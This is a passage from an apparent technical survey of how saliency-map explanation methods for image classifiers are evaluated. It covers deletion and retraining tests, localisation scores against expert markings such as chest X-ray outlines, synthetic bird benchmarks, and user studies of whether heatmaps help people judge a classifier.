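| Head, body, book, grass | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Book, head, body, grass | 0.9, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.325 | 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.575 |

The map that puts the head first scores better on both areas. But the two areas can give opposite results when evidence is redundant. Suppose either ear alone is enough for a probability of 1, and a map ranks the regions as left ear, book, grass, right ear. Insertion reaches 1 at the first step, the best possible result. Deletion stays at 1 until the last step and gives an area of 0.75, the worst possible.

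Some researchers delete the lowest-rated pixels first. With a good map, the probability then stays high for as long as possible. If insertion uses the same fill-in, it produces the same images in reverse order.

The curves depend only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels. A map that gives one pixel 99 per cent of the credit scores the same as one that spreads the credit almost evenly, as long as both rank the pixels in the same order. Other tests use the attribution values. Sensitivity-*n*, for example, removes random sets of *n* pixels and measures how well the sum of their attributions predicts the change in the output.

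### Retraining on the damaged images

Deletion has the same problem as LIME's greyed-out copies, because the score may fall when the image is unfamiliar rather than when important information is gone. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the information needed for classification was still there.

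Remove and retrain (ROAR) adds retraining to the deletion test. It computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the top-rated 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the modified images. The further their accuracy falls, the better the heatmaps are at finding informative pixels.

Hooker and colleagues checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining the model, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 uninformative features had been removed.

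On three sets of photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than an edge detector or a random choice of pixels, and often did worse than the random choice. SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants of it did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average, so the two methods nearly agree when the average gradient is close to zero, as it was for many images.

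Squaring the basic maps, without averaging, made them perform slightly better than random. Squaring moves pixels with strongly negative values from the bottom of the ranking to the top, so part of the poor result probably comes from how the test treated signs.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. The experiments needed 540 altered datasets with five networks for each, or 2,700 networks. Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the heatmaps explain the original network, not the new ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is ambiguous, because a new network can learn to use a dog's right ear after the left one is gone, even if the original network used only the left. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison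 because it measures which pixels are informative in the data, not which ones a given model uses.

### Information in the shape of the holes

Retraining also teaches the new networks to use the positions of the deleted pixels. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object and the test blanks it out, but the network can still answer perfectly from the position of the blank pixels, so the test would rate a correct map as useless.

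Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this happens in practice. They trained a network only on the masks, black-and-white images that show which pixels a method had selected. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for the full photographs.

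They describe the problem with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. If *C* is the class, *M* the mask and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The test is supposed to measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask, which the last term would cancel if the mask were hard to recognise in the altered image. A uniform fill colour makes the mask easy to recognise, so the last term is almost zero and does not cancel the second.

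This may help explain why reasonable methods did worse than a random choice of pixels in ROAR. A mask that follows the object contains information about the class, which a random mask does not.

Rong and colleagues proposed remove and debias (ROAD) to hide the deleted pixels. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the averaging.

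Eight methods were ranked twice, once by deleting the highest-rated pixels first and once by deleting the lowest-rated first. With uniform fill, the two rankings had no correlation. With the new fill, the correlation was about 0.6. Among four related methods, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients came last in one deletion order and first in the other with uniform fill, but first in both with the new fill.

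The better fill also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the highest-rated pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the lowest-rated were. Testing one method took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

ROAD has its own weaknesses. A correlation of 0.6 still leaves considerable disagreement, though Rong and colleagues point out that a method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. Even close agreement between two versions of a test would not prove either correct. Averaging neighbouring pixels also resembles blurring, which may leave information in place.

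### Why the rankings conflict

Poštić and Subašić (2024), in *Extensive evaluation of image classifiers' interpretations*, compared seven methods without retraining, looking separately at pixels with high and low values. DeepLIFT and LRP with the epsilon rule did best overall, and Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM did very badly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found Grad-CAM among the best. For integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeepSHAP (which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values), accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone.

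| Evaluation | What it did | Good results | Poor results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooker and colleagues | Uniform fill, retraining | SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | Gradient, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation |
| *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* | Removal, retraining | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation, DeepSHAP |
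| Binder and colleagues | Blurred squares, no retraining | Guided Backpropagation, LRP | Gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients |
| Poštić and Subašić | High and low values separately, no retraining | DeepLIFT, LRP with the epsilon rule | Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM |

In a ReLU network, the epsilon rule with a small ε gives nearly the same map as gradient times input. So a method that did well in one evaluation may be almost identical to one that did badly in another, despite their different names.

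The treatment of negative values is one cause. Poštić and Subašić found that pixels with negative attributions affected the network about as much as pixels with positive ones. Grad-CAM's ReLU discards the negative values, and a test that checks only the top-rated pixels does not penalise this.

A map's smoothness also affects its test result. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so a retrained network can largely reconstruct a single missing pixel from those around it, but not a whole missing patch. This gives maps with compact bright areas an advantage over speckled ones. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* suggests that Grad-CAM may benefit from this advantage, and supports the idea by showing that smoothing its own method's maps brought their results level with Grad-CAM's.

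The choice of output also matters, since Poštić and Subašić found that a map that explains the logit well may explain the probability badly. Gevaert and colleagues found that results for one dataset often don't carry over to another, even with the same procedure. They recommend running the tests again for each new use.

### Seven methods on breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches by painting them black or white, filling them with the darkest value in the scan, or masking attention so that the transformer could not use them. The table gives the deletion areas for some of the methods, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers, using gradients to make them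 specific to a class.

| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method barely beat a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. The black and white values lay outside the range of real scans, so these patches disrupted the network wherever they were placed. Attention masking separated the methods much more clearly.

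Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout performed best with every fill. Their order depended on the fill, but their confidence intervals always overlapped. Grad-CAM's lead over HiResCAM is more surprising, because Grad-CAM highlighted the unseen band in the blind-spot experiment and HiResCAM did not. But that experiment used a different kind of network, and a few wrongly highlighted patches don't necessarily affect how the other patches are ranked.

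Poolpol and colleagues also found that some comparisons are unfair. Plain attention maps show where the transformer attends regardless of class, while Grad-CAM explains one particular class. When the researchers averaged each method's maps over the three classes, Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for last-layer attention. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from targeting a single class.

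The study covers one task and a network with only 57 per cent accuracy on 116 test scans. An explanation of a weak classifier can still be faithful, but the ranking may differ for a stronger classifier.

### How reliable are the tests?

A test that gives a different order of methods for every photograph is of little help in choosing one. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a way to measure this from psychology, where researchers check whether several raters agree about the same people. Here each photograph acts as a rater that puts the explanation methods in order. Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement:

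$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between photographs, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every photograph gives the same order and 0 if the orders agree no more than chance. Tomsett and colleagues found that deletion tests could be unreliable by this standard, and that tests meant to measure the same property did not seem to do so.

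In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) applied alpha to a different kind of test. They arranged four photographs in a mosaic, two of the target class and two of other classes, and measured what share of a map's positive attribution fell on the target class. For 10,000 ImageNet mosaics and a 50-layer ResNet, alpha was 0.71, meaning that the observed disagreement was 29 per cent of the amount expected by chance. For mosaics of cats and sports cars, alpha was 0.88. For VGG-11, an older and smaller network, it never reached 0.6.

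Scores that also count negative attributions were mostly more reliable, but different scores usually ranked the methods differently. For ImageNet, Fresz and colleagues recommend LRP and SHAP, with reservations. With the ResNet, every method averaged below 0.6 on specificity, one of the scores, on which guessing gives 0.5.

A test can be highly reliable without being valid. A method that highlighted a single pixel on a target photograph would get a perfect share on every mosaic, even though it would explain nothing. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes to raise alpha by changing how the networks are trained, which does not help someone who has to explain an existing network.

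Researchers have also begun to use the tests as training targets. Schinagl and colleagues train a separate network to draw heatmaps that optimize the areas under the deletion and insertion curves. During training they rank regions rather than single pixels, partly to prevent the network from exploiting pixel-level shortcuts. The resulting maps follow object outlines closely, but because the network was trained on those two tests, a good score on them is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness.

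The tests also assume that nobody has tampered with the explanation: people can deliberately alter heatmaps while the predictions stay the same.

Applied researchers still use deletion curves and weight randomization together. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, ran both tests on the Grad-CAM maps of a small network for phones and concluded that its predictions follow the signing hand. Weight randomization can rule out that the maps are only edge detection, and deletion can show that the highlighted pixels affect the score, but neither test measures whether those pixels are on the hand.

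## Tests against object outlines, expert markings and synthetic images

To check whether a heatmap highlights a signing hand, someone has to mark where the hand is. Many datasets already include boxes around objects or outlines of tumours, so researchers can score thousands of heatmaps automatically. But these marks only show where the object is, and the network may have used other parts of the image to recognise it.

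### Pointing, overlap and boxes

The pointing game counts a hit if the brightest pixel of a map lies inside the marked region. The score is the share of hits. Since the other pixels don't affect the score, a map that spreads over the whole picture can score as well as a precise one.

Other scores use more of the map. Let $M_p$ be the map's value at pixel *p*, *B* the marked region, *N* the number of pixels in the image, and *T* the pixels above some cut-off. Then

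$$\text{energy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in B} M_p}{\sum_p M_p}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{\text{energy}}{|B| / N}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{|T \cap B|}{|T \cup B|}$$

If the greyhound covers 20 per cent of the photograph and receives 50 per cent of the map's total brightness, the energy is 0.5 and the lift is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. A uniform map has a lift of 1, and the maximum for this photograph is 5. The overlap, usually called intersection over union, is the Jaccard index applied to areas.

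These scores can rank methods in opposite orders. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used all three on 1,401 everyday photographs, with a cut-off at half the map's maximum:

| Method | Pointing game (%) | Median lift | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 94.7 | 1.71 | 26.1 |
| HiResCAM | 91.4 | 1.63 | 34.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.0 | 1.53 | 37.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 88.2 | 1.40 | 42.8 |

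The marked boxes covered 44 per cent of the image on average, so a broad map overlapped them better than a concentrated one. Choosing a pixel at random would have scored 44 per cent in the pointing game, so the score of 89 per cent was only about twice what chance would give.

Weakly supervised localisation means finding objects with a network trained only on class labels. Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM this way on ImageNet in 2016. They kept the pixels above 15 per cent of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. The ImageNet challenge requires a label as well as a box, so VGG-16's classification errors also count as localisation failures.

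Grad-CAM can locate objects without being trained on bounding boxes. With one guess per image, its error was 56.5 per cent, compared with 57.2 per cent for CAM, 61.1 per cent for gradient maps and 70.9 per cent for contrastive Excitation Backprop. The gradient-map method also used GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its background. With five guesses, CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM, with an error of 45.1 per cent against 46.4 per cent.

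Selvaraju and colleagues also changed the pointing game, which normally uses maps only for objects known to be in the picture. They computed maps for the network's five most likely classes and rejected a class if its map's maximum was below a threshold. Correctly rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.6 per cent and contrastive Excitation Backprop 60.3 per cent. This version uses the strength of the evidence, which is lost when maps are rescaled.

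### When the network uses the background

If a classifier recognises dogs by the lawn, a faithful map highlights the lawn and scores poorly in the pointing game, while a method that outlines the most prominent object scores well. A low score can therefore result from a bad method or from a network that relies on the surroundings, and an unfaithful map can still score highly.

The brain scans tested by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues may be an example of the first case. Two kinds of tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, were similar in size, covering about 2.5 and 3.0 cells of the final grid, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside 46.9 per cent of the meningiomas and only 9.4 per cent of the gliomas. Every method they tested had a lower median lift on gliomas, so the cause probably lies in the scans or the network.

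Their explanation is that meningiomas have sharp edges, so most of the useful evidence is inside the outline. Gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue, and the network may have recognised them by the swelling and displacement there. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by altering the tissue around the tumour and measuring the change in the score.

The same scans provide a candidate for the opposite case. LayerCAM did best in the pointing game among the existing methods, with 30.7 per cent against Grad-CAM's 19.9. But when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised the network's classification layer, LayerCAM's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the originals, compared with 0.33 for Grad-CAM. LayerCAM's maps apparently show structures that the earlier layers respond to, whatever the classifier makes of them. (The comparison used only the last convolutional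 layer, although LayerCAM's designers meant it for earlier layers too.)

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, advise against using the pointing game at all. They tested eight methods on ImageNet photographs with a 50-layer ResNet. All scored between 80 and 93 per cent, with RISE at 91.9, Grad-CAM at 86.3, integrated gradients at 81.7 and LRP at 80.3. Some of the LRP maps had bright noise along the edges of the image, where a single bright pixel can make a map fail the test. This noise did not appear with VGG-16.

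Hits had almost no correlation with deletion scores (between −0.05 and 0.09, depending on the method). That evidence is weaker than it looks, because at least four in five maps were hits, which leaves little variation to correlate. Their more basic argument is that finding an object doesn't explain its classification. For example, if the classes are bird species, a map that covers the whole bird gets a perfect score even though it doesn't show which feature identified the species.

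Newer benchmarks sometimes combine the two aims. *Saliency-Bench*, a collection of standard tests for heatmaps, describes a good map as one that highlights regions with a strong influence on the prediction, "aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning". No map for the lawn classifier could both highlight those regions and match human reasoning.

### Chest X-rays and the radiologists' benchmark

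In medicine, the location of a finding matters because a doctor may use the heatmap to check the diagnosis. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a 2022 study by a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta, which tested seven heatmap methods on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from chest X-rays. The methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion.

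Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others independently outlined the same X-rays and marked the most representative point of each finding to provide a human benchmark. The team scored the heatmaps and the second group's markings against the reference, using overlap and the pointing game (which medical papers often call the hit rate). The main comparison left out findings the network had missed or wrongly detected, because the radiologists had been told which conditions were present.

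Grad-CAM with a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but on average its overlap was still about a quarter lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was almost 30 per cent lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where its overlap was about three quarters lower and its hit rate about two thirds lower. Grad-CAM generally did worst relative to the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

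Accurate classification did not guarantee good maps. The network was very good at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, but the map's brightest pixel lay on the device in only about 36 per cent of cases. For two conditions, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference was better than the radiologists', but its hit rate was not better than theirs.

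The Decoder's *Clinical AI* reports that the team suspected the poor results came from enlarging the maps from 14 by 14 cells to about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each cell then covers a square about 140 pixels wide, which is too coarse for a small lesion. But coarseness can't be the whole explanation, because integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP assign a value to every pixel and generally did worse than Grad-CAM. The team acknowledged that the networks might be at fault instead of the heatmap methods.

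*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) points out that the human benchmark measures how well one group of radiologists agrees with another, so it is not an upper limit on performance. The radiologists in the reference group had 18 and 27 years of experience, and those in the benchmark group had 9, 10 and 18. There was apparently no step in which they settled their disagreements.

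The 2026 paper compares markings with a guess based only on where a finding usually appears. This check is useful because chest X-rays have a similar layout, so a fixed point over the heart would find most enlarged hearts without any network. Even the radiologists' own markings scored differently when the size of the scoring boxes changed, and there was no reason to prefer one size over the other.

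### Medical tests from 2025 and 2026

The gap to radiologists persists in newer work. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) measured Grad-CAM's hit rate at the hospital that supplied the training images, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on images from other hospitals:

| Findings | DenseNet-121 (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) | Radiologists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
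| Stanford, those with a human benchmark (520) | 57.5 | 38.1 | 88.8 |
| Stanford, all (827) | 54.1 | 36.8 | |
| NIH (191) | 48.7 | 18.8 | |
| Vietnam (1,243) | 32.7 | 22.4 | |

Both networks scored higher at Stanford than at the NIH, so the maps did not simply get worse away from the training hospital. The mix of findings may explain part of this difference. At the NIH, the DenseNet's maps hit 96.4 per cent of enlarged hearts, which are large and always in about the same place. The transformer's lower scores may partly reflect how the researchers adapted Grad-CAM to it, since Wall and colleagues counted many possible versions.

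Differences in scoring make results hard to compare between papers. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) uses the Stanford outlines to compare a patch-based network that has built-in explanations with three post-hoc methods. Its overlap score also includes findings that the network missed or falsely detected. This is closer to what a doctor would experience, but it mixes classification errors with location errors.

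The cut-off also matters. *MedicalPatchNet* sets one cut-off per condition on separate validation images. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) chose the best cut-off for each brain scan by comparing the map with the true tumour outline, which would not be available in practice. Even with this advantage, the overlap was 0.26 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.16 for both Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. Grad-CAM++ scored highest here, but in the blind-spot experiment it put more of its map in the unseen band than Grad-CAM did. The two tests used different networks and measure different things.

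### Birds with removable parts

Object outlines don't show which evidence a network used, but researchers can design images in which they control the evidence. In one such test, CLEVR-XAI, a network answers questions about computer-generated scenes, and researchers check whether the heatmap highlights the object each question is about. The test assumes that a network that answers correctly used that object.

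*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) went further by measuring what each network depends on. It uses rendered cartoon birds with five removable parts, chosen from 4 types of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 9 of tail and 6 of wings. Of the 2,592 possible combinations, 50 serve as species. The 50,000 training and 500 test images vary in viewpoint, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4 per cent of the test birds.

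The removable parts also avoid a problem with most deletion tests, which create images unlike those the network was trained on. Hesse and colleagues removed up to five parts at random from half of the training images and accepted as correct any species that matched the remaining parts. Because the network was trained on birds with missing parts, the drop in its score when the beak is removed reflects the loss of the beak.

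To compare different kinds of explanation, they converted each one into an importance for every part. For a heatmap, this is the sum of the attributions within the part. For ProtoPNet, they used the boxes around the matches, weighted by the similarity and by the prototype's connection to the class. They then scored three properties from 0 to 1:

- Completeness combines four checks. The highlighted parts should be enough to identify the species, keeping only those parts should preserve the prediction, and removing them should change it. The fourth check penalises highlighting parts or background objects that have little effect, because a map that highlights everything would pass the other three.
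- Correctness compares the order of the parts' importance with the drop in the logit when each part is removed by itself. If ρ is the average rank correlation, the score is (1 + ρ)/2, so an unrelated order scores 0.5.
- Contrastivity uses two other species, each of which shares two different parts with the bird in the image. The map for each species should give more importance to the parts that belong to it. Guessing scores 0.5.

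Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and method, including these:

| Network | Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
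| ResNet-50 | LIME | 0.86 | | |
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | LRP adapted to transformers | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| BagNet | Built-in | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| ProtoPNet on ResNet-50 | Built-in | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Hesse and colleagues gave LIME no score for correctness or contrastivity because they treated its map as binary, although LIME's regression produces a coefficient for every superpixel.

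BagNet, which had the best average, classifies small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, so its calculation has nearly the same form as a heatmap. The network can matter as much as the saliency method. For example, Grad-CAM was among the best methods on VGG-16 but mediocre on the ResNet.

Grad-CAM's correctness on the ResNet is 0.55, close to chance, even though it divides the logit exactly among the cells of the final grid. This is probably because each cell has a huge receptive field and the birds' parts are small, so a cell's exact value is a poor measure of how much the part beneath it matters.

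Correctness was the weakest property overall. RISE on the transformer scored highest, at 0.79, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.58. The test causes some of the shortfall, because removing one part at a time undervalues redundant parts. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified network that processes each part separately.

### ProtoPNet's result and the limits of the test

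ProtoPNet's correctness of 0.24 corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52, so the parts it rated highest tended to matter least. Its boxes included the parts needed to identify the bird, but also many that had no effect. It classified 94 per cent of the birds correctly, so a failure to learn the task can't explain the low scores.

Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 of ProtoPNet's matched patches. In only 510 did the patch and its prototype have a part in common, such as a beak. About 26 per cent of the patches touched none of the five parts, and 18.5 per cent covered four or five of them. (The body isn't one of the five parts, so some patches in the first group may show the body instead of the background.)

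These results fit the earlier evidence that ProtoPNet's boxes are often in the wrong place. They may not apply to its similarity scores, which don't depend on how the boxes are drawn. Hesse and colleagues warn that there may be no single correct way to turn an explanation into part importances, and that comparisons between different kinds of explanation are not entirely fair.

Small differences in the table mean little, because training the same network twice changed the average of the three scores by up to 0.04. The cartoon birds are also much simpler than photographs, though more realistic backgrounds and textures hardly changed the results. More importantly, the background contains no clue to the species, and nearly all the networks learned to ignore it. FunnyBirds therefore can't test whether a heatmap would reveal that a network relies on the background, and Hesse and colleagues recommend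 using it alongside tests on natural images.

### ProtoPNet as the reference

*Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (Amorim, Abreu and colleagues, 2023) measured how closely eight post-hoc methods matched ProtoPNet's heatmaps. It treated those heatmaps as the correct answer, in place of outlines or synthetic images, because ProtoPNet's explanation is part of its calculation. The networks classified small patches of lymph node tissue as benign or malignant.

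An ordinary network and a ProtoPNet were trained on each of three architectures. The saliency methods were ranked by how closely they matched ProtoPNet, using ten similarity scores borrowed from research on where people look in pictures. SmoothGrad and occlusion were closest overall, while LIME and DeconvNet were furthest away. The order varied between architectures and between prototypes. For one prototype on a 152-layer ResNet, DeconvNet was closer than SmoothGrad or occlusion.

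The approach assumes that ProtoPNet's heatmaps are faithful to ProtoPNet. The deletion tests, the spatial misalignment results and FunnyBirds all cast doubt on this. Each heatmap also shows similarity to a single prototype, whereas the post-hoc maps explain a class score.

It also assumes that two separately trained networks use the same regions. Amorim and colleagues support this by showing that the networks' predictions agree, in 97.5 per cent of cases for the DenseNet pair. But the networks in that pair had error rates of 1.9 and 2.5 per cent. With only two classes, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so these error rates guarantee agreement on at least 95.6 per cent of the patches, whatever regions the networks used.

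Amorim and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for the ranking, which is that ProtoPNet's smooth maps may favour methods whose maps are also less fine-grained. They propose repeating the comparison with IAIA-BL, an extension of ProtoPNet that learns from detailed expert markings and produces finer maps. These maps would be a sharper reference, but training the model on the markings would also make its maps resemble what experts expect to see.

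## What people can do with the explanations

Researchers can compute deletion curves and overlap scores without anyone looking at a heatmap. User studies test whether explanations help people with tasks such as predicting a classifier's answers, judging its accuracy, noticing its errors or discovering that it relies on a shortcut. An explanation that helps with one task can be useless for another.

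### The founding studies

The best-known demonstration of LIME uses a classifier that identifies wolves by the snow around them. Ribeiro and colleagues made the classifier bad on purpose by choosing 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They trained a simple model on features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

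In one experiment, 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered these questions again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same photographs.

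| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no control group looked at the photographs twice without LIME. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, or taken the repeated question as a hint. The conditions also favoured LIME, because the shortcut was a large, visible region that superpixels capture well, and the students already knew that classifiers can learn shortcuts.

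Grad-CAM's first user study tested whether people could tell which class a map explained. Online workers saw maps for photographs that contained two kinds of object, and chose which of the two the map showed. They were right in 61.2 per cent of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4 per cent with Guided Backpropagation. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so Guided Grad-CAM helped by only about 11 points and Guided Backpropagation did not help, which fits the evidence that its maps barely depend on the class. The study did not include plain Grad-CAM maps.

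In a second experiment, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, for photographs that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. So the workers favoured the better network with either method. But since Guided Backpropagation mostly reconstructs the image, they may have been judging how clean the explanations looked.

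### Estimating a classifier's accuracy

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME in an experiment with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant saw only one type of map. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they looked at three photographs with heatmaps and estimated what percentage of the class's images a 50-layer ResNet would classify correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs the network would get right.

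| Method | Average error of the accuracy estimate (points) | Wrong predictions about single photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 | 37 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 | 39 |
| LIME | 21.3 | 40 |

Grad-CAM did significantly better than LIME and Guided Backpropagation on the first task, but significantly better than only LIME on the second. The differences are small, and the display may explain part of Grad-CAM's lead. Its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's background was faint and Guided Backpropagation had none. However, all three groups also saw the original photographs above the maps.

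No group worked without heatmaps, so the experiment cannot show that any of the methods helped, and the error rate of 37 per cent gives some reason to doubt that they did. A 50-layer ResNet classifies roughly three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so someone who always answered "correct" would be wrong about only a quarter of typical photographs, though the photographs in the experiment may have been harder than average.

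Participants trusted the three kinds of map about equally and were equally satisfied with them, so their opinions didn't show which method worked best. Automatic tests were also a poor guide, since Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of seven measures, including deletion, but people did best with Grad-CAM.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether people made better estimates for classes whose maps had better scores. Better deletion scores were associated with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, but better insertion scores were associated with worse estimates for LIME. With only 12 classes, one or two unusual classes could produce such patterns.

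Whether an explanation helps people also depends on the classifier. Kares and colleagues describe an earlier study by Colin and colleagues in which Grad-CAM helped people predict the answers of one classifier but not of two others.

### Believing wrong predictions

Most user studies compare heatmaps only with other heatmaps. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) designed tasks that work for both heatmaps and prototypes. They tested Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on photographs of birds, with 50 online participants for each method and task. They hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than their knowledge of birds.

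In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct species, with a 25 per cent chance of guessing correctly.

| Result (%) | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
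| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| Picked the right species when the network was right | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |
| Picked the right species when the network was wrong | 26.4 | 32.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. With Grad-CAM, they believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. The gap between the two was largest with ProtoPNet, at about 20 points, but people still believed 53.6 per cent of the wrong predictions.

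Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage trust even in wrong answers. The results clearly show that people could not detect errors reliably. They don't show how much the explanations added to people's trust, because nobody judged predictions without them. (With the species names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to go on.)

In the task with four species, people using Grad-CAM did very well when the network was right and no better than guessing when it was wrong. The likely reason is that the most convincing map tends to belong to the species the network chose. Kim and colleagues also asked people which species the network had chosen, and people answered correctly in 53.6 per cent of the cases where the network was wrong. Grad-CAM therefore helped people to predict the network's answer, but not to tell whether it was right.

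Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching patch. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06) and no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's. This confirms, with ordinary users, that the networks measure similarity differently from how people judge it.

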